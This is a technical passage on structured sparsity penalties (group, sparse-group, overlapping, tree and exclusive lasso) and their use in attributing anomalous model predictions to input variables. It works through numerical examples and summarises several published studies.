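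If we rotate the axes so that the first one runs through this point, its coordinates become $(3.16, 0)$, although the point has not moved. The lasso now gives $(1.16, 0)$, which is $(1.10, 0.37)$ in the old coordinates. Before the rotation it gave $(1, 0)$, so its result depends on the choice of axes. The group penalty gives $(1.10, 0.37)$ in the old coordinates both times, because rotating the axes within a block does not change the block's length.

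Whether that is an advantage depends on what the axes mean. If the two entries are the scores of temperature and humidity, the axes are meaningful, and a result that drops humidity tells the reader something. Inside a block of directions in a network's activations the axes are usually arbitrary, and a result that depends on them is an artefact. (Block sparsity for activations also has a probabilistic derivation.)

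Rotation doesn't change the group penalty, but rescaling does. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, point out that the standard algorithm for the group lasso assumes that the variables within each group are uncorrelated and equally scaled. Transforming the data to meet this assumption changes the problem and, in general, its solution. For yes-or-no inputs that encode a category, such as the day of the week, the transformation is harmless only if every category occurs equally often.

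The *count version* of the group penalty, $\lVert v\rVert_{2,0}$, is the number of blocks that are not entirely zero. Dropping a block adds $\tfrac12\lVert u_g\rVert_2^2$ to the squared-distance term and reduces the penalty by $\lambda$, so the shrinkage step leaves a block unchanged if its length exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and otherwise deletes it. With $\lambda = 2$, that limit is 2, so $(3, 1)$ stays $(3, 1)$. The remaining blocks do not shrink, which makes the count more faithful to the sizes of the scores. But the count is not convex, and combining it with a loss generally requires a search over subsets that becomes intractable as the number of groups grows. The sum of lengths is a convex substitute for it.

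### Groups and single items together

A surviving group in the group lasso keeps all its members. If only Saturday and Sunday affected the prediction, the explanation would still list seven days. The *sparse group lasso* of Friedman and colleagues penalises both levels:

$$\Omega(v) = \lambda_1\sum_g \lVert v_g\rVert_2 + \lambda_2\sum_i |v_i| .$$

At a nonzero entry of a surviving block, the gradient condition is $u_i - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i) = v_i\,(1 + \lambda_1/\lVert v_g\rVert_2)$. So $v_g$ points in the direction of the soft-thresholded block, and its length follows as before:

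$$v_g = \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\lVert \tilde u_g\rVert_2},\, 0\Big)\,\tilde u_g, \qquad \tilde u_i = \mathrm{soft}(u_i, \lambda_2).$$

The lasso step shrinks each entry, and the group step then shrinks the resulting vector. If the threshold of 2 is split into $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ for the lasso step and $\lambda_1 = 1.5$ for the group step, $(3, 1)$ becomes $(2.5, 0.5)$ and then $(1.03, 0.21)$. The ratio between the entries grows from 3:1 to 5:1 because the lasso step reintroduces the dependence on the axes.

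### Overlapping groups

One variable may belong to several groups. Temperature could be in a weather group with humidity and in a season group with the month. Suppose $u = (3, 0.5, 0.5)$ for humidity, temperature and the month, with $\lambda = 1$. Penalising the sum of the two groups' lengths as before gives $(2, 0, 0)$. The weather group is still nonzero, but its temperature entry is now zero.

*Group Lasso with Overlaps* (Obozinski, Jacob and Vert, 2011) explains this result. The penalty sets some groups to zero, which amounts to selecting the others whole only when the groups are disjoint. When groups overlap, a variable stays only if every group that contains it stays, so the penalty removed temperature when it set the season group to zero.

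Their alternative, the *latent group lasso*, writes $v$ as a sum of vectors $a^{(g)}$, one per group and each zero outside its group, and penalises $\sum_g \lVert a^{(g)}\rVert_2$. A variable stays if any of its groups stays. With the same numbers, the season vector is zero, the weather vector is $(3, 0.5)$ after shrinking, and their sum is $(2.01, 0.34, 0)$. In a regression, this is the same as giving each group its own copy of a shared variable. The groups then no longer overlap, so the ordinary group step applies.

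The plain penalty with overlaps has no such formula. Jenatton and colleagues write the solution as

$$v = u - \sum_g c^{(g)},$$

where the correction $c^{(g)}$ is zero outside group $g$ and no longer than $\lambda$ times the group's weight. The algorithm visits the groups in turn. At each one it takes what the other corrections leave of $u$ within the group, and sets the new correction to that vector, cut down to the permitted length if it is too long. With disjoint groups one round suffices and gives the formula for the group lasso. With overlaps the corrections interfere, and the rounds continue until they settle. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) notes that the computation is still efficient if one measures a block by its largest entry instead of its length.

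Both penalties in the example used the same groups and numbers, but only one produced an explanation that included temperature. An explanation based on overlapping groups is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which penalty produced it.

### Trees

In a tree, a breed of dog should be active only if "dog" is active too. Jenatton and colleagues obtain this by making a group out of every node together with all its descendants, a construction that goes back to earlier work in statistics. The *tree norm* is

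$$\Omega(v) = \sum_{j} \omega_j\, \lVert v_{D(j)}\rVert_2 ,$$

where $D(j)$ contains node $j$ and everything below it, and $\omega_j$ is a positive weight. Setting a group to zero removes a complete branch, so when a node goes, its descendants go with it. The plain rule for overlapping groups, awkward for the weather variables, is what a hierarchy needs.

The incentive is easier to see in the count version, which adds a penalty for each group that contains at least one nonzero entry. When a breed is active without "dog", the group of "dog" already counts because the breed belongs to it, so leaving out "dog" doesn't lower the penalty.

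These groups overlap, but any two are either nested or disjoint. Jenatton and colleagues proved that a single pass is then exact if it applies the group step at each node, from the leaves to the root. For example, a parent might have value 2 and its two children values 3 and 0.5, with a threshold of 1 at every node.

1. Each leaf is a group of one. The step takes 3 to 2 and 0.5 to 0.
2. The root's group contains all three nodes, which now stand at $(2, 2, 0)$, with length 2.83. The factor is $1 - 1/2.83 \approx 0.65$, and the result is $(1.29, 1.29, 0)$.

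The order matters because the root step multiplies all the values by one common factor, which leaves zeros at zero and signs unchanged, so the leaves' solutions remain valid. Going from the root down gives $(1.45, 1.18, 0)$, for which half the squared distance plus the penalty is 4.98, compared with 4.95 for the correct answer. The one-pass result also holds when the penalty uses the largest entry instead of the length, but not for most other norms. With ordinary lengths, the number of operations is proportional to the number of nodes, as it is for the lasso. The sparse group lasso is a two-level tree with single entries as leaves, so its formula has the same two steps.

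The tree rule depends only on which entries are zero. If the parent in the example had started at 0.01, it would have ended at about 0.005 and its child at about 1. This pattern would satisfy the hierarchy, but the parent would contribute almost nothing to the output.

### Competition within a group

*Exclusive sparsity* reverses the group lasso. Campbell and Allen (2015), in *Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso*, study the penalty

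$$\Omega(v) = \tfrac12\sum_g \lVert v_g\rVert_1^2 = \tfrac12\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i\in g}|v_i|\Big)^2 ,$$

which sums absolute values inside each group and squares the total. For a positive entry the gradient condition is $v_i - u_i + \lambda\lVert v_g\rVert_1 = 0$. This is soft thresholding again, with a threshold $\tau = \lambda\lVert v_g\rVert_1$ that rises with everything else the group keeps, and so the members compete. If the $k$ largest entries survive, adding up their conditions gives

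$$\tau_k = \frac{\lambda}{1 + k\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |u|_{(i)} ,$$

where $|u|_{(1)} \ge |u|_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the absolute values in descending order. The right $k$ is the largest one for which $|u|_{(k)}$ still exceeds $\tau_k$. Campbell and Allen believed that no closed solution existed and updated one entry at a time. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Highly Efficient Algorithm for Solving Exclusive Lasso Problems*, later gave an exact routine whose cost is little more than that of sorting the entries, and reported mistakes in two earlier derivations.

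The difference from the other penalties appears when one group is weak:

| Penalty, with $\lambda = 2$ | Strong group (3, 1) | Weak group (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Group lasso | (1.10, 0.37) | (0, 0) |
| Exclusive | (1, 0) | (0.33, 0) |

An empty group has a threshold of zero, so its largest member in magnitude always stays nonzero unless all the group's values were exactly zero beforehand. The penalty can also leave more than one member nonzero. For example, it shrinks $(3, 2.9)$ to $(0.64, 0.54)$.

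Gregoratti, Mestre and Buelga (2021), in *Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection*, describe the result as a few active entries in each group, spread evenly over all groups. They also note that, for four variables, competition within the exclusive groups $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ gives exactly the same penalty as the latent group lasso with the overlapping groups $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,4\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, which are the four ways of taking one variable from each exclusive group.

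Exclusive sparsity suits cases in which one of several alternatives must apply. Campbell and Allen use it to estimate the concentrations of known molecules from a spectrum in which each molecule's signal may appear at any of eleven slightly shifted positions. The eleven positions form a group, and only one of them is correct. Exclusive sparsity is riskier for explaining a prediction, because the explanation would name a weather variable even if the model hardly used the weather. Campbell and Allen had the same problem when they tried to choose the penalty's strength by checking which variables recur across subsamples of the data. False variables recurred too, because every group must contribute something.

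Their simulations also suggest that the penalty alone adds little when correlations are high. They put 100 variables into five groups, with one relevant variable in each group. With correlations of up to 0.9 both within and between groups, the exclusive lasso found 2.18 of the five relevant variables on average, and the ordinary lasso found 2.16. A version of the exclusive lasso that used a weaker penalty and then kept only the largest coefficient in each group found 3.76. Applying the same selection step to the ordinary lasso found only 1.76, so the improvement came from combining that step with the exclusive lasso penalty.

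### When groups are easier to recover than single items

So far the vector $u$ was given. In practice an investigator estimates the scores from a limited number of altered inputs, and the right grouping can reduce how many of these the estimate requires. Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, worked out the conditions for linear regression. Let $p$ variables fall into $m$ disjoint groups, and let $s$ of the true coefficients be nonzero. Suppose that $g$ of the groups, with $k$ variables in total, cover all the nonzero ones. Leaving out constants and the chosen confidence level, their bounds on the squared error from $n$ observations are

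$$\text{group lasso: } \frac{k + g\ln m}{n}, \qquad\qquad \text{lasso: } \frac{s\ln p}{n}.$$

The logarithms come from having to search for the relevant variables or groups. The lasso has to find each of the $s$ nonzero coefficients among $p$ candidates. The group lasso has to find only $g$ groups among $m$, but it must then estimate all $k$ coefficients in them, including any that are really zero. Grouping therefore helps when a few groups contain many relevant variables and few irrelevant ones, so that $k$ is close to $s$. The analysis also requires that the variables are not too nearly redundant. This condition is weaker for the group lasso because it has to hold only for sets made up of whole groups.

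Their simulations used 512 variables, 64 of them relevant, and 192 observations. In the first simulation, the relevant variables filled 16 of 128 groups of four. In one typical run, the lasso's error was 34% of the length of the true coefficient vector, and the group lasso's was 4%. In the second, the groups matched the relevant variables poorly. Each of the 32 groups held 16 variables, and the 64 relevant ones were scattered over 16 groups. The lasso's error was 36% and the group lasso's was 67%. Averages over 100 runs at each sample size showed the same pattern.

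The bounds are only a rough guide to such cases. For the first simulation, the numerators are about 142 for the group lasso and 399 for the lasso, which is consistent with the outcome. For the second, they are about 312 and 399, which still favours the group lasso, but it did much worse than the lasso. The groups containing the relevant variables had 256 coefficients in total, more than the number of observations.

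When groups differ in size, an unweighted penalty also favours the large ones. Suppose irrelevant variables have values of about 1 from noise alone. A block of nine has length 3 and passes a threshold of 2, while a single variable does not. The usual correction, which Friedman and colleagues give, multiplies each group's penalty by the square root of its size, which raises the threshold for the block of nine to 6. Huang and Zhang used this weighting and still found a bias towards large groups. They mixed 32 large groups with 32 groups of one and made four groups relevant. The group lasso did better than the lasso when all four were large and worse when all four were single variables.

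Even with the right groups, the penalty makes the scores it keeps too small. The block $(3, 1)$, for example, lost almost two thirds of its length. This shrinkage worsens infidelity but not comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which don't depend on the sizes of the selected scores. A simple remedy is to use the penalty only to choose items and then refit their scores without it, as Campbell and Allen do in their simulations.

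For explanations, $n$ is the number of altered inputs, and each one requires a run of the model. Good groups can therefore greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate an attribution. However, the bounds apply only to the linear coefficients that best fit the chosen alterations.

### An example: choosing the terms of an ANOVA decomposition

Bartel, Potts and Schmischke (2021), in *Grouped Transformations and Regularization in High-Dimensional Explainable ANOVA Approximation*, use the group lasso to find out which variables, and which combinations of variables, a function depends on. The *ANOVA decomposition* (for "analysis of variance") writes a function as a sum with one term for every subset $S$ of its input variables:

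$$f(x) = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S), \qquad f_S(x_S) = \text{(average of } f \text{ over the variables outside } S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x_T).$$

The term for the empty set is the overall mean. The term for one variable is what knowing that variable adds to the mean, and the term for a pair is what the two add jointly beyond their separate effects.

If each variable in the earlier example $f = x_1x_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mean is $\tfrac14$, the single terms are $\tfrac12x_1 - \tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12x_2 - \tfrac14$, and the pair term is $(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)$. At the point $(1,1)$ all four terms equal $\tfrac14$ and sum to the output, 1. The interaction, which two separate scores could not represent, has its own term. The decomposition is also complete in the earlier sense, with the mean as the baseline. If the input variables are independent, splitting each term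 equally among its variables gives the Shapley values, here $\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac38$ for each variable.

With $d$ variables there are $2^d$ terms, so Bartel and colleagues keep only those with up to two or three variables and assume that few of these matter. They build each term from waves of different frequencies that vary only with the variables in that term. The coefficients $c_S$ of those waves form one group, and the fit minimises

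$$\tfrac12\sum_j \Big(y_j - \sum_S\sum_{k\in S\text{'s waves}} c_k\, w_k(x_j)\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_S \lVert c_S\rVert_2 ,$$

where $y_j$ is the output at the sample point $x_j$ and $w_k$ is a wave. An ordinary lasso would be a poor choice here, since a smooth term normally needs many frequencies at once, and dropping a few of them would not make the explanation simpler. The group lasso drops entire terms. The groups also have a direct meaning. Because the waves are orthonormal, $\lVert c_S\rVert_2^2$ is the variance that term $S$ contributes, and its share of the total variance (the term's *Sobol index*) measures the term's importance. The penalty is thus the sum of the terms' standard deviations.

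The first test used a function of nine variables, the sum of three products of three variables each, with no variable in more than one product. All nine single terms, nine of the 36 pairs and three of the 84 triples are therefore active. From 10,000 random sample points, the group lasso clearly separated the active terms from the others, both without noise and with 10% noise added. The groups had almost equal sizes, between 25 and 27 coefficients, which removed the bias towards large groups. With noise, however, the relative error of the fit was 20%, compared with 17% for a squared penalty followed by a separate selection of terms. The researchers also set $\lambda$ by comparing the fits with the true function, which is impossible with real data.

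The second test used records of 45,199 people from the 1994 US census to predict from twelve attributes whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model had 79 terms: a constant, the single attributes and their pairs. The group lasso classified at most 86.08% of people correctly. The squared penalty reached 86.15%, which rose to 86.30% after the researchers used Sobol indices to cut the model to 35 terms. The gap between the best results is small, about 20 people in a test set of 9,039. The group lasso's trouble shows more clearly in the fall in accuracy as its penalty grew and removed more terms, and in the terms it kept, which were not the ones the Sobol indices had picked out. Bartel and colleagues suspect that income in these data depends a little on many terms, so no small set of them is right. Unequal group sizes cannot be the reason, since every group except the constant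 had 81 coefficients.

Both methods ranked capital losses as the most important attribute, accounting for about 25% of the variance under the squared penalty and 35% under the group lasso. The calculation assumes that the twelve attributes are independent and evenly distributed, but attributes such as age, education and marital status are not.

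## Tracing an anomalous prediction to input variables

The building manager wants to know why the meter reading differs from the prediction, so the scores have to depend on both numbers. Idé and Abe proved that the scores from LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients do not depend on the meter reading. They call these methods *deviation-agnostic* because, for a given input, the scores are the same whether the reading matches the prediction or is far above or below it.

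### Why the observation drops out

Explaining the deviation $F(x, y) = f(x) - y$ instead of $f(x)$ leaves every score unchanged. Integrated gradients uses only the slopes of $F$ with respect to the input variables, and subtracting $y$ doesn't alter them. A Shapley value averages differences between two expected outputs, one with variable $i$ known and one without it, and the $-y$ in both cancels.

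The proof for LIME takes one more line. LIME draws points $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ near the input and fits a linear model with intercept $\beta_0$ and coefficients $\beta$. Fitted to the deviation, it minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(f(x^{(k)}) - y - \beta_0 - \beta^\top x^{(k)}\big)^2 + \nu\lVert\beta\rVert_1 .$$

Let $b = y + \beta_0$. The intercept $\beta_0$ can take any value and isn't penalised, so minimising over $b$ and $\beta$ is exactly the problem LIME solves for $f$ alone. A different meter reading therefore changes $\beta_0$ but not the scores $\beta$.

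Idé and colleagues illustrated this with a sombrero-shaped function of two variables, which has a central peak surrounded by a shallow trough. At the point $(1, 0)$, on the side of the peak, the function is about 0.10. An observed value of 0.2 would fit a point nearer the centre, while a value of 0 would fit one further out. LIME gives $x_1$ a score of −0.29 in both cases, because that is the function's local slope.

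Idé and Abe also showed that the three methods are closely related. Integrated gradients, averaged over many baselines, match the Shapley values up to the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion. As the baseline approaches the input, integrated gradients per unit of change approach LIME's coefficients without the penalty. The match with the Shapley values does not extend to higher-order terms. For $f = x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, while the Shapley values are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

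All three proofs rely on $y$ entering $F$ only by subtraction. The squared deviation $(f(x) - y)^2$ has the derivative $2(f(x) - y)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ with respect to $x_i$, which does depend on $y$. The problem therefore lies partly in the choice of quantity to explain, and Shapley values can take account of an anomaly if one computes them on a suitable anomaly score.

### Likelihood compensation

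Idé and Abe's method, *likelihood compensation*, looks for the smallest correction to the input that would make the observation likely. Prediction error is usually the vertical distance between $f(x)$ and $y$ at a fixed input. Likelihood compensation instead measures horizontally how far the input would have to move, with $y$ held fixed, before the model predicted something close to $y$.

The method needs a probability to judge how likely a reading is, but the model outputs only a number. The method therefore assumes that observations follow a normal distribution with mean $f(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It estimates $\sigma^2$ from the model's squared errors on other readings, giving more weight to those with similar inputs. In the building data, the distribution of raw wattage had two peaks, for day and night, but the deviations from the model's predictions had only one, so the assumption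 seems reasonable there. The negative log of a reading's probability under this distribution is also the anomaly score used to flag it.

Maximising the probability alone doesn't settle the correction. With two input variables, a whole curve of corrected inputs may give the prediction $y$. A penalty chooses among them, and the full problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{\big(y - f(x+\delta)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 .$$

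The entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$ of the solution are the attribution scores. Where the model's errors are usually large, $\sigma^2$ is large, and an error of the same size leads to a smaller correction. To explain a whole day, one averages the first term over the day's 24 readings and solves for a single $\delta$.

Idé and Abe chose the elastic net because the lasso selects arbitrarily between correlated variables, a serious fault in a method meant to assign responsibility. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief that corrections are few and small. Idé and colleagues note that this prior could also rule out impossible inputs.

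The model is a black box, without a formula, gradients or training data, but anyone can run it on new inputs. The algorithm alternates a gradient step with the shrinkage step for the lasso, and it estimates the slopes by trial. It nudges variable $i$ by a small random amount $h$, records the change in output divided by $h$, and averages ten such ratios to get $s_i$. (The 2021 version fitted a linear regression to 1,000 random points around the input.) With step size $\kappa$, one round is

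$$u_i = (1-\kappa\mu)\,\delta_i + \kappa\,\frac{y - f(x+\delta)}{\sigma^2}\,s_i, \qquad \delta_i \leftarrow \mathrm{soft}(u_i, \kappa\lambda).$$

Suppose $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, with slopes 2 and 1, the observation is 5 above the prediction, and $\sigma^2 = \lambda = \mu = 1$. Starting from zero with $\kappa = 0.1$, the gradient step gives $(1, 0.5)$, and the shrinkage step shrinks this to $(0.9, 0.4)$. The prediction is now 2.8 below the observation, and the next round gives $(1.27, 0.54)$.

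The search starts near $\delta = 0$ and finds a local solution. If the model does not predict $y$ anywhere near the input, the search stops where the slopes are zero and leaves part of the prediction error unexplained.

### Results on housing data and on the building

Likelihood compensation's scores are easy to read because each is a change in a particular variable. Idé and Abe trained a random forest on 13 variables from the Boston Housing data, which give the median home price in 506 districts, and examined the held-out district with the largest anomaly score. LIME gave the average number of rooms a positive score because prices generally rise with rooms. Likelihood compensation gave it a negative score because the district's homes had slightly too many rooms for their low price.

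An input can be unusual without being relevant to an anomalous prediction. In the California Housing data, which has 20,640 records, the most anomalous record had a far larger average household than normal and a far lower median income. Yet household size received almost no correction, because it has almost no relation to house value. The largest correction was an increase in income, which was too low for homes of that value.

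Idé and Abe then compared the methods on the five most anomalous records in each of three datasets. The third dataset recorded diabetes progression in 442 patients, and the model was a neural network. For each method, they took the quarter of the variables with the largest absolute scores and measured its overlap with likelihood compensation's top quarter. The Z-score in the last column is a variable's distance from its mean in standard deviations.

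| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| California Housing | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The deviation-agnostic methods mostly identified the same variables but differed more in direction. On California Housing, the signs from LIME conflicted with those from likelihood compensation for 52% of the variables. We would expect this pattern if the models are roughly linear near these inputs. The update formula multiplies every slope by the same prediction error, so $y$ determines the sign and size of the correction but hardly affects the order of the variables. Idé and Abe conclude that the older methods "cannot be a viable solution for anomaly attribution". That is fair if a user needs to know which way each variable was off, but it seems too strong if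 they only want a list of variables to inspect.

The comparison also uses likelihood compensation as the standard, so it measures agreement between methods. Nobody knew which variables were responsible for any of these anomalies.

The evidence on stability and running time is clearer. Shapley values need a sample of typical inputs, and on Boston Housing they depended heavily on which sample was used. Over ten random samples of 100 records, the score for the rooms variable in one district had a standard deviation larger than the score itself. In the 2021 experiments, the exact Shapley calculation took about an hour per record on a laptop, compared with several seconds for likelihood compensation.

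For the office building, the researchers had one month of hourly data and a commercial prediction tool. They first interviewed ten professionals, whose priorities were knowing the uncertainty of forecasts and diagnosing past anomalies. The anomaly score was conspicuously high on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. Around the 19th, likelihood compensation highlighted the time of day and the yes-or-no inputs for Saturday and Sunday, three of the twelve inputs. The building had used electricity as it would on a weekend. Both 2 and 19 October were national holidays, so the researchers ruled out a fault in the building as the likely cause. LIME's scores showed only the ordinary weekly pattern at every penalty strength up to 1.

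This is a good result because the method pointed to the calendar before anyone had mentioned a holiday, but it covers only one building and two episodes. The researchers also set the penalty strengths ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.5$) to give the sparsity and scale that the experts preferred, so the experts' approval is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

The corrected input is also odd, because it describes a Thursday that is partly a Saturday and partly a Sunday. The model never saw such a day in training, so its output for this input may mean little.

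### Correcting whole groups

The seven day-of-week inputs are a natural group. Likelihood compensation can treat them as one if the group lasso penalty $\lambda\sum_g\lVert\delta_g\rVert_2$ replaces the elastic net and the group shrinkage step replaces the soft threshold in each round. There seem to be no published tests of a group or tree penalty on corrections to regression anomalies, so the following is derived from the objective and has not been tested experimentally.

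In the same example, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, the miss is 5, and the variance and all penalty weights equal 1. The miss that remains after the correction is $r = 5 - 2\delta_1 - \delta_2$.

- **Lasso.** If only $x_1$ moves, its gradient condition is $-2r + 1 = 0$. So $r = 0.5$ and $\delta_1 = 2.25$. Moving $x_2$ as well would reduce the loss at a rate of only 0.5 while the penalty rose at a rate of 1, so $x_2$ stays put.
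- **Elastic net.** The conditions are $\delta_1 = 2r - 1$ and $\delta_2 = r - 1$. Substituting them into the definition of $r$ gives $r = 8 - 5r$, so $r = 1.33$.
- **Group lasso, with both variables in one group.** The condition is $r\,(2, 1) = \delta/\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The right side has length 1, so $r = 1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$, and $\delta$ points in the direction $(2, 1)$.

| Penalty | Correction | Remaining miss |
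|---|---|---|
| Lasso | (2.25, 0) | 0.50 |
| Elastic net | (1.67, 0.33) | 1.33 |
| Group lasso | (1.82, 0.91) | 0.45 |

The model gives $x_1$ twice the weight of $x_2$, and only the group correction keeps that ratio. The lasso hides the role of $x_2$ altogether, and the elastic net stretches the ratio to 5:1. For any linear model with weights $w$ in a single group and a positive miss $m$, the same steps give

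$$\delta = \max\!\Big(m - \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{\lVert w\rVert_2},\, 0\Big)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2} .$$

Each variable's correction is proportional to the model's weight on that variable, so a variable with zero weight gets no correction, even if it shares a group with important ones. A squared penalty alone would also keep the corrections proportional to the weights, but it could never set a whole group to zero.

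The example also qualifies the usual argument for the elastic net, because the objective does not include correlations in the data. With a linear model, the lasso puts the entire correction on the variable with the largest weight, and its choice is arbitrary only when weights tie. Two correlated sensors will tie if training happened to split the weight evenly between them, but another training run might split it unevenly.

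With several groups, the group lasso behaves the same way at the group level. For a linear model, it assigns the whole correction to the group with the largest $\lVert w_g\rVert_2$. Suppose a third variable, with weight 2.1, forms its own group. The pair has norm $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and receives the correction, although the new variable has the largest single weight. If the penalty includes the usual adjustment for group size, the pair's value falls to $2.24/\sqrt2 \approx 1.58$, and the single variable receives the correction instead. The explanation therefore depends on the convention for group sizes, even when the model is unchanged.

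A tree penalty fits this task less well. If $x_2$ is the parent of $x_1$, the penalty is $|\delta_1| + \lVert\delta\rVert_2$ and the correction is $(1.26, 1.68)$. This changes the parent more than the child, although the parent's weight in the model is half the child's. If $x_1$ is the parent instead, the correction is $(2.25, 0)$, the same as for the lasso. Because the choice of tree affects the correction so much, it would need a good justification, and there is seldom one for the input variables of a regression model.

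For the building, a group penalty would keep or drop the seven day inputs together, and a correction could lower Thursday while raising Saturday and Sunday. The corrected inputs would not be guaranteed to represent a possible day without an explicit constraint, such as limiting the correction to one of the other six days and trying each in turn.

The nearest published experiment concerns a classifier. In *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2026) looked for changes to motion-sensor recordings that would make a network classify a faulty knee exercise as correct. Eight sensors on the legs supplied 48 channels, sorted into 16 groups, one for acceleration and one for rotation at each muscle. Their method blends the faulty recording with the most similar correct one. Each group has a *gate* between 0 and 1 that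 controls how much of the blend is applied, and a penalty pushes the gates towards zero and away from intermediate values. The penalty is related to the group lasso but not identical to it.

| Method | Success | Groups changed | Channels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channels, no groups | 90.0% | 11.2 | 23.2 |
| Gates alone | 90.7% | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| Gates after Shapley ranking | 94.7% | 8.2 | 18.0 |
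| The same, with a fixed cut-off | 88.7% | 5.2 | 11.5 |

The gates alone changed almost as many groups as the method without groups. Results clearly improved only when the researchers first ranked the groups by Shapley values and discarded the lowest. The difference between 90.0% and 94.7% is seven recordings out of 150, from one run on one dataset. The corrections that changed 8.2 groups were also slightly larger overall than those from the single-channel method, and the classifier was less confident in the results (80.8% against 88.2%). Chukwu and colleagues measured how compact the corrections were and whether they worked. They did not ask physiotherapists to use them, nor did they test whether the chosen groups had caused the original classification.

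### Shapley values of an anomaly score

Many anomaly detectors predict no separate $y$. They learn what normal inputs look like and give each new input a score $e(x)$, such as its negative log-probability or the error an autoencoder makes in rebuilding it. Takeishi and Kawahara applied Shapley values to this score directly, which raises the familiar problem of what to do with the variables not yet revealed. Setting them to their averages can make a normal input look strange. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, instead let the hidden variables take whatever nearby values make the input look most normal:

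$$v(S) = \min_{z}\; e(z) \quad\text{with } z_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S \text{ and } z \text{ close to } x.$$

So $v(S)$ is the part of the anomaly that the variables in $S$ make unavoidable. Suppose three sensors normally agree, and the score is the sum of their squared pairwise differences. They read $(3, 0, 0)$, for a score of 18. If the readings outside $S$ can take any value, fixing one reading still allows a score of 0, because the other two could match it. Fixing the first and second readings forces a score of at least 13.5, while fixing the second and third still allows a score of 0. The Shapley values are then 10.5 for the first sensor and 3.75 for each of the others, so the first sensor gets most of the blame but not all of it. If there were only two sensors, reading $(3, 0)$, each would get half.

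An exact calculation needs a separate minimisation for every subset of variables. Takeishi and Kawahara run only one for each variable and one with all variables hidden, then average those solutions to approximate the solutions for the other subsets.

In their main test, the researchers took normal records, shifted one randomly chosen variable by one to two standard deviations (or flipped it, if binary), and checked how highly each method ranked the altered variable. A method's score is the average of one over that rank, so a method that always ranks the variable first scores 1 and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. Across six datasets and four detectors, the new method was best or joint best in 12 of the 24 combinations. With a mixture of normal distributions as the detector, it scored 0.95 on a dataset with 166 variables, where integrated gradients scored 0.32. With the same detector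 on a dataset of network attacks, it scored only 0.56, while the simple approach of scoring each variable separately got 0.87. When the researchers altered three variables at once, the differences between methods shrank.

Unlike the housing comparison, this test has a known answer. But random shifts to single variables are easy anomalies to trace, because the other variables in the record don't change in response. For real anomalies, the researchers had to use the variables that differed most between the normal and anomalous records in place of a known answer, and the results were less consistent.

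The same construction works for a regression model with $e = (y - f(x))^2/2\sigma^2$ and $y$ held fixed. In the example with $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and a miss of 5, the score is 12.5. If the hidden variables can move freely, changing either one alone could remove the whole miss, so each gets 6.25. The corrections followed the model's weights, but these scores don't, because they measure whether a variable was needed for the anomaly, not how far it would have to move. Under both methods, a variable that doesn't affect the model's output gets zero.

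### Learning the groups from the anomaly

So far the investigator has supplied the groups, but the anomaly itself can also determine them. Hyperspectral images, for example, record a hundred or more wavelengths at every pixel. The usual way to find anomalies in them is to split the image into a regular background and a sparse remainder $E$, treating each pixel's spectrum as a group. But a vehicle on an airfield covers many neighbouring pixels, and nobody knows its shape beforehand. In *Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection via Group Sparse Low-Rank Tensor Factorization*, Yu, Dai and Zhang (2026) therefore estimate the grouping along with the anomaly.

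Their penalty uses the fact that, for a pixel whose remainder has length $e_{ij}$,

$$e_{ij} = \min_{\theta_{ij} > 0}\Big(\frac{e_{ij}^2}{2\theta_{ij}} + \frac{\theta_{ij}}{2}\Big).$$

If every pixel has its own $\theta_{ij}$, the sum over the image is the ordinary group penalty. If $N$ pixels must share one value, the minimum becomes $\sqrt N$ times the length of their combined remainder, which is the group lasso with its correction for group size. The method limits how often $\theta$ may change between vertically or horizontally neighbouring pixels. The groups are the regions where $\theta$ is constant, and they range from the whole image when no changes are allowed to single pixels when changes are unlimited.

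Two pixels with remainders of 3 and 3 have a total penalty of 6 whether or not they share a group. With remainders of 3 and 1, the total is 4 in separate groups and 4.47 in a shared one. Merging therefore leaves the penalty unchanged for equally anomalous pixels and raises it for unequal ones, so when the limit forces pixels to merge, the group boundaries with the lowest penalty follow the edges of the anomaly.

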